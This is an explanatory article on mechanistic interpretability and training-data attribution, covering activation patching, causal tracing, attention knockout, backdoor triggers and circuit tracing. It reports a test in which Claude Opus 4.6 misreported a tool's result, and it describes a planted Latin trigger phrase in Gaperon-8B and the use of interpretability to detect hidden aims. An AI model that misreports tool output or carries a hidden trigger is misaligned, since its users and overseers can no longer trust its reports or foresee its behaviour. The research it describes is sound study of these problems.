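# Tracing information flow inside AI models and auditing their training data

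## What does it mean to trace a model's behaviour through its network and back to its data?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. It is in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers design a training process that sets the weights, rather than writing the model's rules by hand. In almost all cases they do not understand the resulting mechanisms, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). Two lines of research try to explain the model's behaviour after training. Mechanistic interpretability studies the computation inside the trained network, while training data attribution and the auditing of training sets study the text the network learned from.

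A fault from early 2026 is an example of what both kinds of tracing try to explain. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the test report that accompanies a release) that earlier versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. In the card's example, a distressed user wrote in English at three in the morning that their mother was asleep in the next room and that they were sitting up drinking vodka, and the model replied in Russian.

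The word "vodka" did not cause the model to answer in Russian, although it seems the obvious cause. Anthropic's researchers had identified a feature (a pattern in the network's internal numbers that stands for a recognisable concept) for Russia. It became active at "next", the sixth word of the prompt. "Vodka" is the thirteenth, and in this kind of network a later word cannot affect the computation at an earlier one. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) also replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. Across five such transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, they found signs of the target language inside the model well before it wrote in that language.

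One question, about mechanism, is which internal steps turned this English prompt into a Russian answer. Another, about data, is what in the training produced a network in which those steps occur. (The investigators later found faulty fine-tuning examples that fitted the pattern.) Answering one question does not answer the other, because a complete account of the steps would not identify the documents to delete, and a list of bad documents would not explain how the network came to treat "next" as a hint of Russian.

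### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the design as a set of running vectors to which each part of the network adds something. The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A learned table turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. In Gaperon-8B, the eight-billion-weight model that Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, took apart, $d$ is 4,096. The vector then passes up through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Gaperon-8B, and each layer adds to it twice:

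$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h \text{Attn}_i^{l,h}, \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $i$ is the position in the text, $l$ is the layer, and $h$ runs over the layer's attention heads. The running vector $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$. The network's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input, while its weights are the same for every input.

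An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one:

$$\text{Attn}_i^{l,h} = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j^{l-1} W_{OV}$$

The attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one. They determine how much the head takes from each position $j$, and the learned matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it takes from the vector there and in what form that arrives. Because $j \le i$, "vodka" could not have set off the Russia feature at "next".

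MLP neurons, the other kind of component, work on one position at a time. Each neuron computes a number from how well the incoming vector matches a learned pattern, scales a learned output vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

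Since everything in the stream was added to it, the logit of any token is a sum, with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original token vector. For the Russian reply, one could in principle list how much each head raised the score of the first Russian token. However, the network also rescales its vectors, so the logit separates into these terms only if one treats the scale as fixed. A more serious problem is that the list covers only direct contributions. A head in layer 3 may add nothing directly to the Russian scores but still supply input that a neuron in layer 30 depends on. Most of the work in this field goes into tracing such indirect effects.

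### Where information can go

Information can move between positions by only two routes, as *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) sets out. Attention carries it forward in the text and upward in the network, from layer $l$ at one position to layer $l+1$ at a later one. The written token carries it back down the network. The top layer yields probabilities, the program uses them to pick a token, and that token enters the bottom layer at the next position.

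The downward route carries very little information. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most $\log_2 100{,}000$ bits, or about 17, while the vector it is computed from has thousands of entries. The intermediate states stay in memory, but only layers above the one that produced a state can read it. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) call this computation "depth-frozen" in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*. For example, a result that emerges at layer 20 is available to layers 21 and up at every later position, but never to layer 5.

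Tirosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Biran and colleagues (2024) on questions that need two steps. The network sometimes worked out the intermediate answer in too late a layer for the remaining layers to finish the second step. Feeding that result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of the failures.

A transcript can omit the step that mattered, even if it includes pages of written reasoning, because information can move through attention without appearing in the text. The idea "this person is Russian", for example, could travel from the word "next" to the reply this way. But a conclusion reached at the top of the network can be passed back to the bottom only through a written token, so the text records everything passed down. Without such a token, the network has to form the conclusion again from scratch.

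The guarantee holds only for the standard design. Wang and colleagues built a transformer that feeds the whole top-layer vector back into the next input. Their one-billion-weight models matched or approached standard ones trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text. Tirosh and colleagues feed back a trimmed version of the model's probabilities over next tokens, in models of up to a billion weights. If commercial developers adopt designs like these, investigators will have to monitor another channel that carries information without writing it as text.

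### How training sets the weights

Training begins with a measure of error, the loss. For language models it is the negative log of the probability that the network gave to each token that actually came next:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. A correct token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that got 0.01 adds 4.6. The gradient is the list of slopes: for each weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The training program nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, takes the next batch of text, and repeats.

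Pretraining uses an enormous and mostly general body of text, and yields a network that can continue almost any text. Post-training then shapes the network into an assistant. Its methods include supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that score well. A model's ability to write Russian will mostly come from pretraining. Its habit of choosing one language or another for a reply could come from either stage, so anyone tracing the cause has at least two places to look.

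None of this specifies which concepts the network should form. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains that concepts arise because they help the network predict the next token. If distinguishing passages about the Golden Gate Bridge from passages about the Brooklyn Bridge improves prediction, training will produce an internal direction that separates them. Training could plausibly produce a direction that tracks a writer's native language for the same reason.

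When training stops, only the weights remain. Each document changed a great many of them by tiny amounts, and they contain no record of which documents changed which weights.

### What counts as a cause

In both lines of research, the working definition of a cause is something whose removal changes the outcome. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that methods from separate communities share this test and differ mainly in what they take away. Write $f(x)$ for the output of interest, say the logit of the first Russian token on prompt $x$. In the simplest version, the effect of a component $c_k$ and the effect of a training example $j$ are

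$$\gamma_k(x) = f(x) - f_{\text{without } c_k}(x), \qquad \psi_j(x) = f_{\text{trained on } D}(x) - f_{\text{trained on } D \text{ without } j}(x)$$

where $D$ is the training set. One can also take away part of the prompt, as in the champagne test.

The formulas look alike, but removing a component takes one more run of the network, while removing a training example means training the model again without it. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) described repeated retraining as prohibitively compute-intensive. Much of the mathematics of data attribution exists to estimate $\psi_j$ without retraining.

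Removal can also miss items that matter. If two heads can each produce the Russian reply on their own, removing either one changes nothing, so the test assigns zero to both. Duplicate documents in a training set raise the same problem. One remedy is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages an item's effect over every possible subset of the others. But $n$ items have $2^n$ subsets, so exact calculation is infeasible for large sets.

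Even with these flaws, the test is much better than correlation. Beckmann and Queloz retell the best-known illustration, from work by Templeton and colleagues (2024) on Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature in that model became active for the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in images, and reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. This correlation didn't show that the feature affected the model's behaviour. The researchers then forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, and when someone asked the model about its physical form, it said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature can drive behaviour, but testing whether the model needs it in ordinary use requires removing it.

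Correlation can also miss a real cause. Gaperon-8B's makers planted a trigger during pretraining, a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French, so the cause in the data is already known. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from activations, to tell French from English at each layer. The probes worked at every layer on ordinary French text. After the trigger, however, they classified the activations as English across layers 17 to 26, although the model was about to write French. Yet scrambling the activations at the last position, at any layer, stopped the switch. Scrambling also damages the model's other abilities, but a more targeted test also suggests that these activations cause the switch. When the researchers copied the intact activations into runs with a corrupted trigger, the preference for French returned,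 with most of the recovery appearing between layers 3 and 7.

When people trace an output to training data, resemblance is what most often misleads them, because a search of a large enough corpus will nearly always find something similar to the output. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training samples behind induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" appears again, these heads raise the probability of "B". The samples with the highest estimated influence, which few people would have picked by topic, included XML, LaTeX, database rows and a meaningless string that repeated the letters "Aczg".

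Chen and colleagues then checked the estimates by retraining small models of 14 to 160 million weights. When they cancelled the effect of the high-influence samples (at most a tenth of the total), the heads formed late or weakly, and when they duplicated the samples, the heads formed sooner. Removing the same number of random samples made almost no difference. The altered runs still ended up with comparable head scores, so the samples affected when the heads formed but apparently not whether they formed. A claim about what caused the heads therefore has to specify which of these outcomes it explains.

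### What the explanations are for

The most immediate use of tracing is debugging, because how to fix a fault depends on its cause. Anthropic describes a test in which a software tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the tool had returned 491. A trace of the computation showed that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier result outweighed the tool's. Features linked to deception were also active, which suggested a deliberate lie, but they came on after the misreport, so the model seems to have registered the mismatch without having planned it. Retraining the model against lying might have missed the fault, which lay in how it weighed its own answer against the tool's.

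Hidden aims are harder to detect, and they are the reason many safety researchers care about this work. Sharkey and colleagues include among the field's goals monitoring for signs of dangerous cognition, editing the mechanisms behind it and predicting behaviour in untested situations. Behavioural testing alone can miss hidden behaviour, since a tester who never types the nine Latin tokens sees an ordinary English-speaking model. The probe results show that looking inside the model can also fail if one looks only for the expected signal. An auditor with the training set could search for the phrase, but only with some idea of what to look for.

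Copyright and privacy disputes over training data mix up two claims that need different evidence. The first, presence, is that the developer trained the model on a particular novel or patient's record. The second, influence, is that the model would have written something else without it. A book can be in the training set and have no measurable effect on any output, especially if the set also contains other copies or long quotations of it. That may matter little to an author who objects to the copying itself, but a great deal to one who wants a share of the revenue from a particular output.

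Regulators could want any of these explanations, but their access limits which ones they can get. Tracing a computation requires the weights, or at least the activations. Properly testing whether training data caused a behaviour requires the training set and the means to retrain the model. An outsider who can only send prompts and read replies can do neither. In the Russian case, they could have shown that the word "vodka" didn't cause the behaviour, but very little else.

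## How can one tell which parts of a network carry a piece of information?

Someone who has a model's weights can record every activation while the model answers a prompt, but they can't tell from this record alone which activations affected the answer.

Attention weights already form a map of the connections between tokens, but *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) explains why such maps mislead. A head's effect also depends on the vector it copies and on what the MLP layers then do with the result, so a head can put 90% of its weight on a token and copy almost nothing from it. *LIG* cites earlier experiments in which attention weights correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and cases where randomising the weights barely changed accuracy.

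Probes have a similar weakness. A probe may read a property that is present in the activations but that no later layer uses. Jin and Harrasse summarize this as "Decodable ≠ used ≠ real" in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, and add that a linear probe can separate even randomly assigned labels in a space with enough dimensions. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) describes a disagreement among researchers about how powerful a probe should be. A weak probe can miss information, while a strong one can do so much of the computation itself that its success reveals little about the network.

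Mutual information once seemed to offer a way around the choice of probe. It measures how much uncertainty about the input $X$ disappears once one knows a layer's activations $T$:

$$I(X;T) = H(X) - H(X \mid T)$$

where $H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, in a paper that *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reprints, reported that training has two phases. The error falls quickly, and then each layer slowly compresses its representation of the input. Saxe and colleagues (2018) found no compression phase in networks with ReLU, a common activation function that turns negative values into zero. According to Spiridonov and colleagues, others later did find compression with ReLU on some tasks, and a review of the dispute concluded that the results depended heavily on how each team estimated mutual information.

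Mutual information is a poor measure here because a trained network is deterministic. If 1,000 different inputs produce 1,000 different activation vectors at each layer, then every layer holds all $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits about which input it was, both before and after training. Researchers who sorted the activations into bins got other values, but those values depended on the size of the bins. Mutual information also ignores how hard the information is to extract. For example, an encrypted letter holds as many bits about its contents as a plain one, provided that no two letters encrypt to the same text. Spiridonov and colleagues instead measure how well a simple decoder can rebuild a layer's input from its output. This avoids the estimation problem, but a high score only shows that information survived the layer, and finding out whether the network uses it requires an intervention.

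### Swapping activations between two runs

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run. Vig and colleagues introduced it to the study of language models in 2020. A popular test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. A convenient score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". With made-up numbers, the procedure goes like this:

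1. Run the original (clean) prompt and save every activation. The score is 4.
2. Run the altered (corrupted) prompt. The score is −1.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, say the output of one attention head at the last token, with its saved clean value. The later layers then compute as usual. The score is 3.

The fraction restored is

$$\frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{3 - (-1)}{4 - (-1)} = \frac{4}{5} = 80\%$$

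Repeating the third step for each component and position gives a map of where the difference between the two prompts matters.

The 80% does not mean that the head holds 80% of the information. The same information passes through several places in turn, so percentages from different places need not add up to 100. Patching the residual stream at the last position after the top layer is uninformative, because the logits come from that vector alone and the patch therefore always restores everything.

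The direction of the swap also matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes denoising, which puts clean activations into a corrupted run to find what is sufficient to restore the behaviour, from noising, which puts corrupted activations into a clean run to find what is necessary for it. When either of two heads can supply the answer alone, patching them one at a time identifies both under denoising but neither under noising, as with any removal test. If the answer requires both heads, the results reverse. An investigator who tries only one direction can therefore miss both heads.

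### Causal tracing and the location of facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used denoising to study where a model retrieves facts. They gave 1,000 factual prompts, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" (answer: "Seattle"), to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens. The noise had three times the spread of ordinary token vectors. They then restored clean activations and measured the probability of the right answer. They called this procedure causal tracing.

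The noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one residual stream vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the contributions of MLP layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network store facts and retrieve them when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. They then rewrote facts by changing the weights of a single such layer. On one benchmark the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

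In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this reasoning one fact at a time, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit should work best at the layers where that fact's tracing effect is strong. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

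Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. This also undermines the original argument, because if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at layer 6 is hardly evidence that the fact was in layer 6. Hase and colleagues also designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, with a noised subject and the true answer as the target. Tracing predicted success on this task to some extent, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

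The emphasis on MLP layers may not hold for every model either. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family, early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers at the last token of the subject. It also argues that Meng and colleagues' method for isolating the MLP layers did not remove enough of attention's influence. Causal tracing can still find activations that carry a fact during a run, but that is different from finding the weights one should change.

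### Patching a single connection

Patching a head also changes everything that uses its output, so the result doesn't show whether the head affected the answer directly or through another head. Path patching limits the swap to one connection. Wang, Variengien and colleagues developed it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to explain how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, completes the sentence about Mary and John.

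To test the connection from A to B, they ran the original prompt but computed B's input as if A had processed a prompt with three unrelated names. The other attention heads kept their original outputs, so the change in A could reach B only directly or through MLP layers. Everything after B then ran normally. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell sharply, the connection mattered. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents the technique as a general formalism for claims about where a behaviour is located.

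Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. Three heads near the top, which they called name movers, wrote the answer by copying whichever name they attended to. Four heads in the layers below made the name movers attend less to "John". Those four depended on earlier heads that detected that "John" was repeated. Together, the heads find the names, exclude the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

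The repetition detectors mostly pass on where the repeated name first appeared, and little about which name it was. When the researchers patched in outputs with a different position, the score fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the four inhibiting heads. Patching in outputs with a different name at the same position caused less than 8% of that drop. Attention maps could not have revealed this because they don't show what a head copies.

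The full circuit has 26 heads. It kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name when Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages. They also ran a harsher test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the preference that remained in each. The results were close for most removals, but when they searched for the removals that would produce the largest gap, it reached 87% of the original preference. The model therefore has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

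The circuit suggested a way to make the model choose the wrong name. If the circuit works by excluding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. With an extra sentence about Mary, GPT-2 small rated the wrong name more likely 23% of the time, against 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit. Researchers still use the task as a test case, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), partly because the answer is a single token and easy to score.

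### Blocking attention between chosen positions

Only attention links positions within a run, so one can also cut the link between two positions. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) calls this attention knockout. In every head of the chosen layers, the method sets the score from position $r$ to an earlier position $c$ to minus infinity before the softmax that produces the attention weights. The weight $a_{rc}$ becomes zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to one.

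"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" used attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen tokens, on about 1,200 factual prompts in GPT-2 XL and a similar number in GPT-J. The model completed all of them correctly, for example answering "Apple" to "Beats Music is owned by". The experiment stopped the last token from attending to the subject, "Beats Music", in a band of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J). In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

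Geva and colleagues then examined the vector at the subject's last token by applying the model's final output matrix to it, as if the network ended there. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2 XL, the highest-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "suit". In the upper-middle layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens were words associated with the subject. From this and further interventions they described fact recall in three steps:

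- Early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at its last token.
- Attention carries the relation to the last position of the prompt.
- Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector.

They observed this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions. Like Meng and colleagues, they conclude that the subject's last token matters, but they give attention a much larger role in producing the answer.

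Knockout blocks only the direct connection, so information can still arrive indirectly. If a lower layer has already copied something about Beats Music to the position of "owned", the last token can still pick it up there. A large drop is good evidence that information travelled by the blocked route, but a small drop could mean that it took an indirect one.

### Finding routes in a single run

Patching takes many runs and a carefully built pair of prompts. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, extract a map from one run of one prompt. Every vector in the residual stream is a sum, $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, so they score each term by how close it comes to the total:

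$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}, \qquad p_j = \max\left(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\; 0\right)$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose $y = (3, 1)$ is the sum of $z_1 = (2, 1)$ and $z_2 = (1, 0)$. The size of $y$ is 4, and the terms are at distances 1 and 3 from $y$. Subtracting these distances from 4 gives $p_1 = 3$ and $p_2 = 1$, so the first term gets 75% of the importance and the second gets 25%. The algorithm starts from the vector that produces the prediction, keeps the terms whose importance is above a threshold, moves down to the vectors they came from, and repeats.

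This took 5 seconds on 50 examples of the Mary-and-John task, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on patching. The routes consisted largely of heads that Wang and colleagues had found. They also included heads that are important for almost any text, such as those that copy from the previous token. Patching tends to miss these because the model uses them equally for both prompts in the pair.

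The method is fast, but it measures how close a term is to the sum rather than the term's causal effect. A term can dominate the residual stream in one layer and still not affect the answer because a later layer removes it. The method is therefore better suited to finding candidates, which patching can then test. Attribution graphs take a similar approach but use features as their units.

### Misleading contrasts, unnatural activations and backups

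An intervention compares what happened with some alternative, and the choice of alternative can determine the result. Ferrando and Voita show this with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model must complete with a number above 41. Earlier researchers had used prompts whose first year ended in "01" as the contrast, assuming these don't require a comparison. But "00" would still be wrong after "01", and the heads responsible for the comparison were just as important there. They became less important only when the first year in the contrast ended in "00".

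The kind of corruption also matters. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares adding random noise with replacing one token by another. Replacement yields a prompt that could occur in ordinary text and provides a definite wrong answer to use in the score, whereas noise yields vectors that no text produces. However, replacement requires both prompts to have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. For this reason, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which examines how models cope with damaged inputs, limits its patching to replaced words and misspellings and discards any pair whose token counts differ.

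Removing a component raises the same problem of unnatural values. The simplest method, zero ablation, sets the component's output to zero, a value it may never produce. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, describes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it, and suggest that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. They replaced each output with its average over similar sentences, which removes the specific names but keeps the information that the head is outputting some name. Even an activation copied from a real prompt can conflict with the other activations in the run. The network then processes a combination that no prompt would produce, and part of the measured effect may be its response to that conflict.

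The least expected trap turned up when Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once. The preference for the right name should have collapsed, but it fell by only 5%. Other heads, which normally do not move the name to the output, had taken over. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) uses a toy model to separate it from something that looks the same in a removal test. One component outputs $x$, which normally equals the input $u$, and a later component adds $f$:

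$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

With self-repair, the later component's output $f$ is zero while $x = u$ and becomes $u$ when someone sets $x$ to zero, so the combined output is $u$ either way. With erasure, $f = -x$, so the later component always cancels the earlier one and the combined output is zero either way. Removing $x$ therefore doesn't change the combined output, whether the network has a backup or always blocks the information. One can distinguish the two cases by measuring $f$ with and without the removal.

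Partial erasure seems to be common. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven open-weight model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous one had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. This happens in ordinary runs with nothing removed, and it develops during pretraining. It was absent from GPT-2, the model in which Wang and colleagues found backup heads, so the two phenomena probably have different causes. Anyone tracing information may therefore record a signal just after one layer that the next layer partly erases.

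Components can also depend on each other in ways that single removals miss. In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe preemption, where one cause acts and prevents another from acting, and non-transitivity, where A affects B and B affects C but A has no effect on C. They therefore test whole chains of components in GPT-2 small. They also found that circuits extracted from natural text pick up unrelated skills, so they keep only the chains that disappear when they remove the skill being studied from the text. When they deleted a skill's chains, the model could reproduce almost none of its original answers, while deleting about 500 random chains did much less damage.

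### Long reasoning traces

All of these experiments explain one token after a short prompt. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Patching is hard to apply to such long traces because the wording of any two soon diverges, so most positions in one have no counterpart in the other. Token-by-token maps also become unmanageable, since a trace of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million pairs of positions for every head in every layer.

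Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, work with reasoning steps instead. For each pair of tokens they multiply the attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, which estimates how much the connection affects the prediction, and average the absolute values over the heads:

$$I_{t \leftarrow k} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \left| a_{tk}^{h} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial a_{tk}^{h}} \right|$$

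They rescale the scores to add up to one for each token $t$, then average them over all pairs of tokens in two stages. This produces a small table showing how strongly each step, and the final summary, depends on earlier steps. Averaging suppresses noise but can also hide a single decisive token.

Researchers compared correct and incorrect reasoning traces for the same prompts, in open-weight models with between 7 and 32 billion weights. In the lower layers of incorrect traces, influence concentrated on the current step and its neighbours, while the question and the early steps lost influence. In the upper layers, the summary depended mostly on itself and the last few steps. Correct traces kept stronger links to the question and to earlier reasoning.

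*InfoFlow* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attention head can efficiently retrieve only the token with the highest attention score, which is one possible reason for such failures. Retrieving the token with the second-highest score to a given precision takes a number of weights that grows exponentially with the length of the text. If recent tokens have the highest score in every head, a premise from the beginning is hard to retrieve. But the theorem concerns idealised networks, and attention can also combine many positions in other ways, so its connection to real reasoning errors is a guess.

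Xu and colleagues tested their diagnosis by changing the flow while the model was writing. In the lowest quarter of the layers, they raised attention to the question or earlier reasoning whenever its share fell below a set minimum. In the highest quarter, they added a small average of the previous step's vectors at the start of each new step. The accuracy of a 32-billion-weight DeepSeek model rose from 54.9% to 66.7% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but only from 72.6% to 74.5% on the 2024 edition. On average, the intervention raised accuracy by 6.8 points and used about 35% more computation. Using the same computation for longer answers raised accuracy by 1.2 points.

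In 72% of the corrected errors, the model had forgotten a premise or failed to carry an arithmetic result forward, as the diagnosis predicts. The gains also shrank when the researchers applied the changes to more layers. Still, Xu and colleagues call the causal link suggestive, which seems right, because extra attention to the question might help regardless of what caused the original mistake. Their experiment is close to denoising in activation patching. They have not tried the reverse, which would impose the narrow flow on traces that were going well and test whether the answers become wrong.

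## How does circuit tracing map the steps behind one answer?

Patching can show that an attention head affects an answer, but it reveals little about what the head contributed, because a head does many unrelated jobs in different texts. Circuit tracing breaks the computation into smaller steps that people can name. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the steps might run from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin".

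Anthropic researchers described circuit tracing in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Circuit tracing first trains a more readable substitute for part of the network and then looks for the circuit in the substitute (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of the field), whereas most earlier searches for circuits worked on the network itself. A flaw in the substitute can therefore produce a circuit that the original network doesn't have.

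### Why neurons seemed too mixed to use

Many MLP neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so they make poor units for circuit tracing, even though the network already computes with them. One suspected reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Anthropic studied superposition in 2022 using toy networks small enough to understand completely.

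For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if the concepts correspond to the pairs of values (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only one concept is present, the pair of values identifies it. But the first neuron's value changes with all three concepts, so no single label fits that neuron. The arrangement works because a given text involves few of the concepts a network represents, so overlaps rarely cause confusion.

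To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network with many more units than the layer has neurons, and penalise it for using more than a few at once. They hope each unit will then stand for one concept. A sparse autoencoder uses such units to take in an activation and reconstruct it. A transcoder instead uses them to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer.

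### The cross-layer transcoder

In the version that Ameisen and colleagues chose, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Write $x^l$ for the vector that the transcoder reads at layer $l$, and $y^l$ for the real MLP output there. Then

$$a^{l} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\, x^{l}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l}\, a^{k}$$

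The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}^l$ measures how well $x^l$ matches each feature's learned pattern. JumpReLU keeps the result if it is above the feature's threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The decoder matrices turn the active features from layer $l$ and below into $\hat{y}^{\,l}$, an estimate of the MLP output.

The training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l \lVert \hat{y}^{\,l} - y^{l} \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_l \sum_i \tanh\left(c\, \lVert w_i^{l} \rVert\, a_i^{l}\right)$$

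The left part penalises errors in the estimate, and the right part penalises active features. The vector $w_i^l$ joins everything that feature $i$ writes to all layers, and the researchers choose the constants $\lambda$ and $c$. Since tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, a very active feature is penalised only slightly more than a moderately active one, so the right part mainly limits how many features are active.

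The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The largest one for a small 18-layer research model had 10 million features, 88 of them active per token, and an error of about 11.5%.

Letting features write to later layers makes the graphs shorter. Networks often strengthen one signal over several layers, and transcoders that each cover a single layer tend to learn a separate copy of the feature at each layer, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven Copenhagen features with single-layer transcoders. Cross-layer transcoders reduced the chain to features in layer 1. In the single-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforced each other, which the cross-layer graph didn't show.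 The shorter graph is easier to read, but if these features also reinforce each other in the original network, it leaves out part of the real mechanism.

### A substitute for one prompt

The replacement model runs the original model's attention layers as usual but replaces every MLP output with the transcoder's estimate. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded easy cases by testing only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Still, small errors accumulate, because an error in an early layer changes the input to every later layer.

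A substitute that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model, with two changes:

- At every layer and position, they add the exact difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's estimate.
- They freeze the attention weights, and the factors by which the network rescales its vectors, at their values from the original run.

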